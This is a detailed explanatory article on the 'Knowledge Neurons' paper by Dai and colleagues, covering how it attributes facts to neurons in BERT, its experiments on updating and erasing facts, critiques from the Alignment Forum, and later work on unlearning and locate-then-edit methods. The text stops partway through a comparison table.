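# Editing facts through knowledge neurons: the updating and erasing experiments of Damai Dai and colleagues

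## What is a knowledge neuron, and how did the paper find one?

A knowledge neuron is a unit inside a language model that helps the model recall a particular fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea as part of an attempt to change a trained model's answers by hand. People normally correct a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on corrected text and changes weights throughout the network. Dai and colleagues hoped to find the few neurons behind one fact, change the weights attached to them and leave the rest of the model as it was.

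Damai Dai did the work during an internship at Microsoft Research while a student at Peking University. Co-author Zhifang Sui supervised Dai's doctorate, which Dai finished in 2024. Dai now works at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Tech Buzz China (2026).

The paper has two versions. The 2021 version, with five authors, appeared on the preprint server arXiv in April. The 2022 version, which added Baobao Chang as a sixth author, appeared in May at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Dublin. The two versions report different editing experiments, so a result from one does not apply to the other.

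### Facts as fill-in-the-blank sentences

The paper deals only with relational facts, which are triples of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). To test whether a model has such a fact, a researcher turns it into a cloze prompt, a sentence with a gap in place of the tail entity ("The capital of Ireland is ___"), and checks which word the model puts there. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested a range of models this way in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, and said that a model knows a fact if it fills the gap correctly. This test measures only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show where in the model the answer comes from.

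Dai and colleagues worked with BERT-base, the smaller of the two models in Google's original BERT paper. BERT suits cloze prompts because its training consisted largely of restoring hidden words in English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, very few by present standards, and is built around a stack of 12 transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part, which carries information between word positions, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which works on each position separately. Each FFN contains 3,072 neurons, so the search for a fact covers 36,864 neurons.

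A search for knowledge neurons needs more than one prompt per fact, because BERT's answers depend heavily on wording. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* with PARAREL, a dataset with several phrasings for each relation. They started from the templates of Petroni and colleagues and added paraphrases from an earlier automatic collection, from Wikipedia sentences and from their own knowledge of English. Two more experts then corrected the list. The result was 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 templates per relation.

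When Elazar and colleagues asked BERT-base the same question in two phrasings, its answers matched only 58.5% of the time on average, even though it could choose only among answers of the right kind. BERT-base got 45.8% of facts right with the original template and 27.0% right with every template. For the 2022 version of their paper, Dai and colleagues took 34 relations and 27,738 facts from PARAREL, all with single-word answers.

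### The feed-forward network as a memory

The reason for looking in the FFNs comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An FFN has two layers of weights. Geva and colleagues proposed to read the first as a set of keys and the second as a set of values, with one key and one value for each neuron. Leaving out constant terms, the output for an input vector *x* is

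$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i ,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here *k*ᵢ is the key of neuron *i*. Multiplying it by *x* measures how well the input matches the key, and the function *f* reduces negative matches to roughly zero. The result, *m*ᵢ, is the neuron's activation. The vector *v*ᵢ is the neuron's value slot, one row of the second layer. The network multiplies each value slot by its neuron's activation and adds the results, so a neuron with a higher activation adds more of its value slot to the output. Overwriting the slot changes what the neuron adds, which is why it is a way to edit the model.

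The algebra is uncontroversial, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still writes the layer as the same weighted sum. Whether the keys and values mean anything has to be tested. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 stretches of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students in language processing read these texts and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the same word. Topics were more common in the upper layers, and one key in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

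The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text that most strongly triggered the corresponding key. In the upper layers, the two words matched up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

Some of the findings of Geva and colleagues fit less well with the idea of a neuron for a fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the layer's combined output differed from the top word of every individual neuron. So a layer usually combines many memories to produce its output, and editing one value slot changes one term in a long sum. Geva and colleagues also studied a model that predicts each word from the words before it, whereas Dai and colleagues applied their account to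 BERT, which processes the whole sentence at once.

### Scoring one neuron on one prompt

The paper's attribution method scores every neuron by its contribution to the correct answer for a given prompt. It adapts integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to measure how much each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, contributes to a network's output. Dai and colleagues applied the technique to neurons inside the network.

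Take "The capital of Ireland is ___", with "Dublin" as the correct answer. The procedure runs the prompt through BERT and notes the neuron's actual activation at the gap, written w̄. It then sets the neuron to zero and raises it back to w̄ in 20 equal steps. At each step it computes the gradient of the probability of "Dublin", meaning the rate at which that probability would rise if the activation went up slightly. The score is the sum of the 20 gradients, multiplied by the size of a step:

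$$\mathrm{Attr}\big(w_i^{(l)}\big)=\frac{\bar w_i^{(l)}}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar w_i^{(l)}\right)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}$$

$w_i^{(l)}$ is neuron *i* in block *l*, and $P_x(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct answer to prompt *x* when the neuron has the activation in the brackets. *GKnow* (2026) uses the same formula, again with 20 steps, to look for neurons involved in gender. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses the method to find neurons related to social bias.

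Taking a single gradient at the actual activation would require less computation, but it can miss a neuron that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input seems irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 without it. Adding up gradients along the way from 0 to 2 recovers the missing contribution. With 20 steps the sum is 0.9 or 1.0, depending on whether the gradient at the corner is taken as 0 or 1, and the true change is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of steps between 20 and 300, so the 20 steps Dai and colleagues used are at the coarse end of that range.

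They also proved that the attributions always add up to the difference between the network's output at the actual input and its output at the baseline. When only one quantity changes, as in the formula above, its attribution is the whole difference. A neuron's score is therefore how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if someone switched off that one neuron, apart from the error of approximating with a 20-step sum. In a 2021 thread on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a commenter called Paul suggested that the attribution might just be a slightly noisy way of searching for neurons whose removal does harm. The thread has the same title as the paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. The score measures how much a neuron influences the answer, and several accounts of what the neuron does could explain that influence.

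### From one prompt to one fact

A neuron can score high on one prompt for reasons unrelated to Ireland's capital. It may respond to the word "capital", or to sentences that end in a place name. Dai and colleagues therefore refined the list by comparing prompts that state the same fact in different words.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. They then kept only the neurons that passed this cutoff on a large enough share of the fact's prompts. They adjusted this share separately for each relation until its facts averaged between 2 and 5 neurons each. The paper lists two knowledge neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin).

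In the 2022 version, facts have an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons each. The tuning rule nearly guarantees an average in that range, so the number doesn't show how compactly BERT stores a fact. A looser cut-off would have produced more knowledge neurons. The neurons' location is more informative, because the rule doesn't favour any block. Most lie in the top layers, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that upper layers respond more to meaning than to surface wording.

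In the 2022 version, two facts of the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts of different relations share 0.09. The low overlap between relations suggests that the refining step removed most of the neurons that respond to any cloze prompt. The overlap within a relation is large, since each fact has only 4.13 knowledge neurons on average. Between a quarter and a third of the neurons found for Ireland's capital would, on average, also be found for another country's capital, so part of what the method finds seems to belong to the relation rather than the single fact. This is a problem for anyone who wants to change Ireland's capital and leave France's alone, but it helps anyone who wants to remove a whole relation.

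Different wordings of one fact still share the two names, so a neuron that responds to "Ireland" near "Dublin" could survive the refining even if it has nothing to do with capitals. Dai and colleagues checked this for a few example facts, using sentences that contain both entities. The sentences that activated the knowledge neurons most stated the fact, while those that activated them least mentioned both names without stating it. Paul found this unsurprising. If a researcher picks neurons for their response to three things together, such as Azerbaijan, Baku and "capital", then removing one should lower the activation, whatever the neuron does.

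### Silencing and doubling

Dai and colleagues then silenced a fact's knowledge neurons by setting their activations to zero, or amplified them by doubling their activations, without changing the model's weights. In the 2022 version, silencing lowers the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03% relative to its starting value, and doubling raises it by 31.17%. If "Dublin" began at 50%, changes of this size would bring it down to about 35% or up to about 66%.

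A drop was to be expected, since the method selects neurons for raising this probability. Its size is still notable for about four neurons out of 36,864, but roughly 71% of the probability remains. BERT can evidently still reach "Dublin" through neurons below the cut-off or through attention, and in many cases "Dublin" will remain the top answer. In the 2021 version, silencing the neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by about 40%, and Paul likewise argued that they do not seem to contain all the information the model has on the question. The person who had started the Alignment Forum thread agreed, but thought that finding the first 40% would count as progress. Whether the neurons store even that share is disputed, and *Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that they route information from elsewhere.

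An independent reimplementation, *knowledge neurons*, repeated the 2021 version's silencing and doubling experiments on a BERT-base model that ignores capital letters. The results look broadly similar, except that silencing did somewhat more damage to unrelated facts. The programmer suspected a flaw in the comparison, because the code picked the "unrelated" prompt at random and could have chosen another wording of the same fact. Paul also questioned the original result for unrelated facts, in which the correct answers to other prompts lost 0.4% of their probability. The 2021 version called this almost unchanged, but Paul thought it was rather a lot for half a dozen neurons in a model whose training routinely switched off a tenth of its neurons at random.

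To measure side effects of this kind after an edit, the paper also uses perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a text. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each correct word, averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and raises *e* to the result:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_j\Big)$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of 100, as if it were guessing among 100 equally likely words. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. Because perplexity is calculated from the average logarithm of these probabilities, it can rise a lot if the model now gives a few correct words a probability near zero, even if its other predictions have hardly changed.

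## How was a fact updated, and how often did it work?

Updating a fact means making the model give a different answer to the same question. Once the search has found a fact's knowledge neurons, the update takes only addition and subtraction. BERT represents each word in its vocabulary by a vector of 768 numbers, called the word's embedding. A value slot also has 768 numbers, so one can add or subtract an embedding. In the 2021 version, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value slot of each of the fact's knowledge neurons and added the new answer's embedding.

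Adding embeddings makes sense because of how BERT chooses a word. It compares its final vector for the gap with the embedding of every word in its vocabulary, and gives closer matches a higher probability. A neuron with the embedding of "Apple" in its value slot pushes this vector towards "Apple" whenever the neuron is active, provided that later blocks don't cancel the push. Most knowledge neurons lie in the top layers, so few blocks come after them. The method restricts the choice of answers, because a name made up of several words has no embedding of its own.

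### Three examples in 2021

The only evidence for updating in the 2021 version is three examples. The edits changed BERT's completion of "Steve Jobs works for ___" from "Microsoft" to "Apple", of "The official language of Haiti is ___" from "English" to "French", and of "CherryPy was written in ___" from "English" to "Python". CherryPy is a Python tool for building websites, but "English" was a plausible guess because the sentence could also describe a book. The edits changed four neurons for Steve Jobs, five for Haiti and seven for CherryPy, close to that version's average of 5.99 knowledge neurons per fact.

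In all three cases the edit replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Dai and colleagues did not say how they chose the examples or how many other edits they tried. They also gave no figures for how these edits affected the model's other answers. Readers of the 2021 version could therefore tell that the method sometimes works, but not how often.

### The 2022 procedure

For the 2022 version, Dai and colleagues changed the recipe and tested it properly. The search for a fact's knowledge neurons took 13.3 seconds on average, on one graphics processor of the time. They then dropped every neuron that 10% or more of the relation's facts had in common, to keep the new answer from spreading to those facts. For each remaining neuron *i*, they replaced the value slot *v*ᵢ with

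$$v_i^{\text{new}} = v_i-\lambda_1\,e_{\text{old}}+\lambda_2\,e_{\text{new}},\qquad \lambda_1=1,\quad \lambda_2=8$$

where *e* stands for the embedding of the old or new answer. The 2021 recipe is the same formula with both weights equal to 1. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) includes a later test of this kind of edit on GPT-2 XL, a larger model that predicts each word from the words before it.

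Dai and colleagues report that each edit changed about four neurons. The value slots of four neurons contain 3,072 numbers, or about one in 36,000 of BERT-base's weights. The figure of four is a little hard to reconcile with the filter, though. Before filtering, two facts of the same relation shared on average 1.23 of their 4.13 knowledge neurons. Neurons that pass the filter can account for only about 0.4 of those 1.23 shared neurons, so the filter must remove close to one neuron per fact, if not more. Either the edits changed closer to three neurons, or the next neurons in the ranking replaced the ones removed.

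For each of the 34 relations from PARAREL used in the test, Dai and colleagues randomly chose ten facts that BERT had already learned, which makes at most 340 edits. They gave each fact a randomly chosen new answer of the same type. For example, they might replace Dublin with another city, such as Oslo, as Ireland's capital. This is harder than correcting a mistake, because the edit must replace a correct answer the model has learned with an arbitrary one. As a control, they made the same change to the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

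### What the weight of 8 does

Dai and colleagues give no reason for the weights 1 and 8 in their description of the experiment, but a small calculation suggests one. It ignores the later layers and the rescaling (normalisation) that BERT applies between them. Suppose, for illustration, that every embedding has length 1, that the embeddings of any two cities have a dot product of 0.3, and that one edited neuron has an activation of 0.5 on the prompt. This activation is close to the average of 0.485 that Dai and colleagues found for knowledge neurons on web sentences that mention both entities of the fact.

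The edit adds −1 × *e*(Dublin) + 8 × *e*(Oslo) to the slot, and the neuron passes on half of that. A word's score changes by the dot product of its embedding with what the neuron passes on:

$$\Delta_{\text{Oslo}}=0.5\,(-0.3+8)=3.85,\qquad \Delta_{\text{Dublin}}=0.5\,(-1+8\times 0.3)=0.7$$

"Dublin" also gains a little, because its embedding partly resembles that of "Oslo". Only the difference between the gains matters, and "Oslo" gains 3.15 more than "Dublin". The table compares this with the 2021 weights and adds a third city, "Paris".

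| Change in score from one neuron | Weights 1 and 8 | Weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo (new answer) | +3.85 | +0.35 |
| Dublin (old answer) | +0.70 | −0.35 |
| Paris (neither) | +1.05 | 0.00 |
| Oslo's gain on Dublin | 3.15 | 0.70 |

BERT converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so a gain of 0.7 doubles the odds of "Oslo" against "Dublin", while a gain of 3.15 multiplies them by about 23. The lower weights could be enough to change the prediction when the new answer already scores almost as high as the old one, but a random city will usually start with a much lower score.

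In general, with activation *m* and dot product *s*, the new answer gains *m*(λ₁ + λ₂)(1 − *s*) on the old one. This gain depends only on the sum of the weights, so subtracting "Dublin" eight times and adding "Oslo" once would also give 3.15. But that edit would be worse, because "Oslo" would gain only 0.35 on "Paris", compared with 2.8 under the weights that Dai and colleagues used, and the model might well switch from "Dublin" to a city other than "Oslo".

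The formula also shows where side effects come from. The edited slot stays in place for every later prompt, so the neuron will promote "Oslo" in proportion to its activation, whatever the prompt is about. The formula has no term for what the neuron stored before the edit.

### The results

Dai and colleagues measured how often an edit stopped the model from giving the old answer (the change rate) and how often it made the intended new answer the model's top prediction (the success rate). To check for side effects, they measured how much perplexity rose on prompts with the same relation as the edited fact and on prompts with other relations.

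| Neurons edited (2022 version) | Change rate | Success rate | Rise in perplexity, same relation | Rise in perplexity, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 48.5% | 34.4% | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | 0.0% | 10.1 | 4.3 |

About half of the edits left the old answer in place, and only about a third produced the new one. The percentages fit a full set of 340 edits, of which 165 would have replaced the old answer, 117 with the intended answer and 48 with a third one. So when an edit replaced the old answer, the model gave the intended one about 71% of the time. Most failed edits left the model's answer unchanged.

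That failure rate is higher than the toy calculation suggests. Four neurons like the one above would give "Oslo" a gain of 12.6, enough to overturn almost any answer. The later layers and the rescaling must reduce some of that gain, and some knowledge neurons may be barely active on the prompt being tested, since 0.485 is only an average. Dai and colleagues called the success rate "nontrivial" and wrote that editing more of the top knowledge neurons could raise it further, but gave no figures for larger edits. They presented the experiment as a proof of concept and left precise editing to future work.

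They also concluded that the edits had little negative influence on other knowledge. The perplexity figures support this only in part. On other relations, editing knowledge neurons raised perplexity by 7.2, compared with 4.3 for random neurons. Within the same relation, editing random neurons raised it by 1.7 more than editing knowledge neurons did. It is odd that random edits did so much damage there, since they changed only 4.7% of the targeted answers. Perhaps a few of the random neurons happened to be active on almost every prompt. Without any measure of spread, it is hard to know whether the 1.7 difference is meaningful.

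These rises are also hard to judge in practical terms, because the paper gives no starting values for updating and does not make clear whether perplexity covers only the missing word or the whole sentence. In the 2022 version's erasing experiments, perplexity on other relations started between 120 and 144. If the starting values were similar here, a rise of 7.2 would be about 5% or 6%. That is tolerable for one correction, but someone who maintains a model would want to make many, and Dai and colleagues did not test what happens when edits accumulate.

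The 2022 version also includes no results for paraphrases of the edited facts, so it is unclear whether a model that completes "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Oslo" would still answer "Oslo" when the question is phrased differently. It might, because the search keeps only neurons that matter across many of a fact's prompts. But BERT-base gives inconsistent answers across phrasings even before an edit, and a partly successful edit could easily make this worse. Dai and colleagues also did not compare their edits with fine-tuning on the same facts, although avoiding fine-tuning was the point of the method.

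### The objections on the Alignment Forum

Some of these doubts are older than the 2022 experiment. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger started the Alignment Forum thread on the paper in May 2021, when only the first version existed. Hubinger called it probably the most exciting machine learning paper of the year so far and found the updating result "pretty mind-blowing", because such a simple procedure could directly change what a model had learned. Hubinger argued that if one can edit a fact by adding and subtracting embeddings, the feed-forward layers may store facts in a form that people can read, and language models may be much easier to understand than they seemed.

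Hubinger's summary went beyond the evidence by describing the edited model as giving the new answer to other prompts with the same meaning. The 2021 version shows only one prompt for each of its three examples.

Paul, the commenter who had questioned the silencing results, was more sceptical about updating. He said the three examples looked hand-picked and came without any quantitative evaluation, and guessed that the researchers had tried some simple tests, found the effect very brittle and left those tests out. All three edits also moved the model from a wrong answer to a right one. Paul thought this mattered because the model had probably already given the right answer a fairly high probability. In the toy calculation, this is the case where doubling the odds may be enough.

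Paul also objected to the reasoning behind the edit. He argued that adding the new answer's embedding and subtracting the old one's at any layer should make the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. Making this change in the value slot of any active neuron should therefore work, at least crudely, though it would probably disturb other things too. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the neuron had anything to do with the fact. Hubinger conceded that this was possible given the evidence in the paper, admitted that he had perhaps been "too trusting", and noted that all of it could be tested. A note later added to the top of the post withdrew the claim about the year's most exciting paper and called Paul's view "quite reasonable".

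The complaints about the examples don't apply to the 2022 experiment, because Dai and colleagues drew the facts at random and reported the failures along with the successes. The new answers were also arbitrary, so the model was probably not close to giving them before the edits. Paul's guess about brittleness holds up fairly well, since roughly two thirds of the edits failed even with a weight of 8 on the new answer. The 2022 version has no results for the original weights, which would presumably have done worse.

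The random-neuron control only partly answers the objection about active neurons. Editing random neurons had a success rate of 0.0%, so the choice of neurons clearly matters. But a random neuron is often close to inactive on the prompt, and editing an inactive neuron does almost nothing, even if Paul is right. Random neurons are also spread over all 12 blocks, while knowledge neurons are concentrated near the top, where fewer later blocks can alter an added embedding. A fairer control would use neurons that are in the same blocks as the knowledge neurons and equally active on the prompt.

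Dai and colleagues already had something close to this control, but they did not include it in the updating experiment. In the 2022 version, they compared knowledge neurons with a baseline set chosen only for high activation. Silencing the baseline neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%. But those tests depend on what the neurons' value slots already contain, while an update adds something new to the slots. On web sentences that mention both entities of the fact, the baseline neurons had an average activation of 2.472, about five times that of the knowledge neurons. By the formula above, they should push a new answer about five times as hard.

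The baseline neurons would probably have failed on specificity instead. Their average activation on randomly chosen sentences was 2.244, nearly as high as on sentences about the fact, so editing them would push "Oslo" into almost every blank. Knowledge neurons averaged −0.018 on random sentences, which is the best reason to prefer them for editing. But they are evidently active on some unrelated prompts, because editing them still damaged other relations more than editing randomly chosen neurons did.

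## How was a whole relation erased, and how much was removed?

Erasing a relation means making the model lose every fact of one kind, such as everybody's place of birth. In the 2021 version of the paper, Dai and colleagues gave privacy as the reason for doing this, because a model can pick up personal details from its training text. They tested it on place of birth, country of citizenship, occupation and work location, which are private for ordinary people, though not secret for public figures. On the Alignment Forum, Hubinger thought erasing had the most concrete safety applications of anything in the paper, if someone could scale it up to remove all the relevant knowledge.

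The method makes no distinction between people, so a fully successful edit would stop the model from saying where anyone was born, including Mozart. That might suit a developer who wants the model to give no answers of this kind, but it is little use when one person asks for their own details to be removed.

### The two procedures

Both versions find the knowledge neurons of every fact in the relation and keep those shared by several facts. The 2022 updating procedure discards such neurons.

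In the 2021 version, Dai and colleagues selected every neuron that belonged to at least five facts, which gave 6 to 27 neurons per relation. They overwrote the value slots of these neurons with the embedding of BERT's unknown-word token, a placeholder for text that the vocabulary doesn't cover. In the 2022 version, they selected the 20 most frequent neurons for each relation and set their value slots to zero. These 20 slots contain 15,360 numbers, or about one in 7,000 of BERT-base's weights.

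A neuron whose slot is all zeros adds nothing to the output, whatever its activation, so the 2022 erasure has the same effect as silencing those neurons permanently. The 2021 edit instead replaces the slot's old content with something new, so the neuron pushes BERT's prediction towards the placeholder whenever it is active.

Neurons that many facts share can hold only part of the model's knowledge. Each neuron has a single value slot, so when it is active it shifts the model's predictions in the same direction whichever person the prompt is about. It can favour cities over other words, or a common answer such as "London" over a rare one, but it can't by itself favour "Paris" for one person and "Rome" for another. Deleting it may make BERT less likely to answer with a city, but the information that distinguishes the two people's birthplaces remains elsewhere in the network.

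### How many right answers survived in 2021

The 2021 version measured how often BERT filled the gap correctly before and after the edit.

| Relation erased (2021 version) | Neurons edited | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 6 | 2.62% | 1.08% | 59% |
| Country of citizenship | 18 | 43.33% | 26.44% | 39% |
| Occupation | 9 | 1.09% | 0.55% | 50% |
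| Work location | 27 | 32.40% | 12.80% | 60% |

Dai and colleagues concluded that they had erased a substantial portion of the private information, but BERT answered very few prompts about place of birth and occupation correctly even before the erasure. The relations in the paper's dataset average about 816 facts each. In a relation of that size, a fall in accuracy from 1.09% to 0.55% means going from about nine right answers to four or five.

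Citizenship and work location are more informative. After the erasure, BERT kept about 61% of its original accuracy on citizenship and about 40% on work location. Some of the surviving correct answers may be guesses. An Italian-sounding name makes "Italy" a likely answer even if the model has stored nothing about the person, and deleting stored facts wouldn't prevent that guess.

Paul found these results more impressive than those for single facts. He accepted that the neurons were particularly important for the relation, but argued that many things could cause such a drop even if the paper's account of what the neurons do is completely wrong. Neither version tests this by erasing other neurons for comparison.

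### Perplexity in 2022

The 2022 version reports perplexity instead of accuracy. The last column of the table adds the side effects from the 2021 version, which measured perplexity only on other relations.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on it before (2022) | Perplexity on it after (2022) | Rise | Rise on other relations, zeros (2022) | Rise on other relations, unknown-word token (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
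| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 107% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 37% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 128% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | 141% | 10.1% | 13.6% |

Perplexity rose much more on the erased relation than on the others, so the edit was fairly selective. It is harder to tell how much knowledge the edit removed, partly because it is unclear which words the perplexity covers. Dai and colleagues released their own code under the name *knowledge neurons*, but its instructions don't define the measure either.

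The perplexity seems to cover only the missing answer. Prompts about birthplace and prompts about citizenship both consist of a person's name and a few common words. If those words counted, the two perplexities should be fairly close, but before the edit one is about 50 times the other. The four relations also rank in the same order as in the 2021 accuracy table, with the lowest perplexity where BERT was most often right.

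If so, 1 divided by the perplexity is the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right answer. This fell from about 3.6% to 2.6% for citizenship, from 1.7% to 0.7% for work location, and from 0.04% to 0.02% for occupation. Even 0.02% is several times the chance of picking the right answer at random from BERT's vocabulary of about 29,000 entries.

These averages mix facts that BERT predicted correctly before the edit with facts it got wrong, so they don't show how many right answers disappeared. If the edit lowered every correct answer's probability in the same proportion, a country that started at 50% would have about 37% after the citizenship edit and could easily remain the top answer. A work location that started at 50% would drop to about 21%. The 2022 result for citizenship is therefore compatible with BERT still giving most of its original correct answers.

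### Did the unknown-word token damage the model?

Paul also worried about the placeholder. He could imagine it "kind of clobbering the model", in which case some of the lost accuracy would come from general damage. He wanted evidence that the edited model still worked properly, and suspected the perplexity figures might imply quite a lot of harm.

The switch to zeros partly answers this objection, because perplexity on the erased relation still rises when the edit adds nothing new to the network. The placeholder therefore can't be the whole explanation. But we can't tell from the 2022 results how much harm the placeholder did in 2021, because Dai and colleagues changed the choice of neurons at the same time. For place of birth, overwriting 6 neurons with the placeholder damaged other relations more than zeroing 20 did, but for citizenship, zeroing 20 neurons did more damage than overwriting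 18.

A direct test would apply both edits to the same neurons. The independent reimplementation *knowledge neurons* supports both edits, but its documentation includes no comparison of them.

Even with zeros, erasing work location raised perplexity on other relations by 10.1%, possibly because several of them, such as capitals and headquarters, also have cities as answers. Neurons that promote cities in general would help with all of these relations.

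### From BERT to private data

Neither version reports whether the erased facts come back when someone rewords the question or asks indirectly, for example about which country's passport a person holds. The tests also used single-word answers about people in a public dataset, which are quite different from private data such as a leaked phone number.

Later researchers came closer to addressing that problem. In *DEPN* (2023), Wu, Li and colleagues looked for "privacy neurons" behind private details that a model had memorised, and set their activations to zero. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks* (2023) instead used training to learn which weights or neurons to remove. It found sparse subnetworks in several versions of GPT-2, and removing them suppressed chosen collections of relational facts while leaving most of the model's other abilities in place. This is close to the direct search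 that Paul had in mind.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, tested neuron-based erasure on rephrased questions. They used the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. Their dataset, PrivacyParaRel, contains 1,500 invented facts, divided equally between phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, with six phrasings for each fact. They fine-tuned the models on these facts and then tried to remove them.

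For the neuron-based method, Chen and colleagues used a later variant of the attribution method to find neurons, then set those neurons' value slots to zero, as in the 2022 erasure. They compared this with their own method, FeatureErase, which uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature is meant to have one clear meaning, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

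FeatureErase uses the autoencoder to find which neurons are involved in each feature that is active for a private fact. Where the connection between a neuron and a feature is stronger than a set threshold, the method zeroes weights in the second layer of the FFN. Chen and colleagues describe this as more precise than wiping whole value slots, although it is unclear from their formula how the method picks individual weights within a slot.

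| Result after erasing | Neurons, 2B model | FeatureErase, 2B model | Neurons, 9B model | FeatureErase, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private question no longer answered correctly | 62% | 81% | 58% | 70% |
| Same, with the question rephrased | 25% | 77% | 20% | 67% |
| Unrelated question answered correctly | 19% | 60% | 20% | 65% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against neuron-based erasure. On the smaller model, the edit blocked 62% of the original questions, but when Chen and colleagues rephrased the questions, the model still gave the private answer 75% of the time. FeatureErase did much better, but it still left 23% of the rephrased questions answerable, which is a lot for a method meant to protect phone numbers.

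Neuron-based erasure also damaged general text prediction more than FeatureErase did. On the smaller model, perplexity changed by 0.366 with neuron-based erasure and by 0.128 with FeatureErase. It isn't clear whether these figures are fractions or percentages, so only the comparison is useful.

The neuron results are a little odd. An edit that leaves only 19% of unrelated questions answered correctly should also disrupt the rephrased private questions. Perhaps the models answered many of the unrelated questions wrongly from the start, or perhaps fine-tuning had made the private facts unusually robust. It is hard to tell without scores from before the edit. Facts added by fine-tuning may also be stored differently from facts learned in the original training, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary knowledge.

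Another experiment by Chen and colleagues helps explain the side effects. They identified the neurons and features linked to five relations, then varied the share of test facts that came from those relations. When that share was zero, the features were mostly inactive, but the neurons were still active. Deleting such neurons is therefore likely to affect other facts too. FeatureErase reduces this problem, but it requires training the autoencoders first, and so far it can only erase facts, not change them.

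### Can the erased knowledge come back?

A model may stop giving an answer but still store the information in some form. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) argues that apparent forgetting is often only this kind of suppression, and that work on knowledge neurons doesn't directly address the difference.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested whether erased knowledge could be brought back. They erased 18 subjects, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned each edited model on a few paragraphs about the erased subject and asked it four-option multiple-choice questions. The erasure methods they started from all edit the feed-forward layers, but none deletes single knowledge neurons.

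Before this retraining, one of the methods, RMU, had lowered Llama's accuracy to 22.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model appeared to have lost the subject completely. After retraining, accuracy with the earlier methods returned to between 70% and 76%.

Suslik and colleagues suspected that part of the knowledge was in the word embeddings, which these methods don't change. They also removed subject-related features from the embeddings of a small set of words, at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per subject. Combined with their own feed-forward edit, this limited accuracy after retraining to 35%. The retraining paragraphs alone evidently don't supply most of the answers, unless the embedding edit also makes them harder for the model to relearn.

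The question format also made a large difference. With the feed-forward edit alone, Llama answered 10.7% of questions correctly in the open format and 43.8% in the multiple-choice version. BERT's fill-in-the-blank test is closer to the open format because the model has to produce the answer from its whole vocabulary. The 2021 accuracy figures may therefore understate how much information about people's citizenship and work locations remained in BERT after the edit.

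## What did later research on model editing make of the method?

Later researchers mostly used the method of Dai and colleagues as a baseline for comparison with newer techniques, which usually outperformed it by a wide margin. The method's two-step plan of finding where the model processes a fact and then changing the weights there has lasted better, and researchers now call it locate-then-edit.

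### A weak baseline

Kevin Meng and colleagues made an early large comparison in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and the test set CounterFact, which they built from PARAREL. Each of its 21,919 records gives a false answer to write into the model, such as a new city for the Eiffel Tower. Two paraphrases test whether the edit generalises, and ten prompts about similar subjects, such as the Louvre, test whether it is specific to its subject.

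An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. This test is easier to pass than the one Dai and colleagues used, which required the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

| Method (GPT-2 XL, 7,500 edits) | New answer beats old | Same, on paraphrases | Right answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
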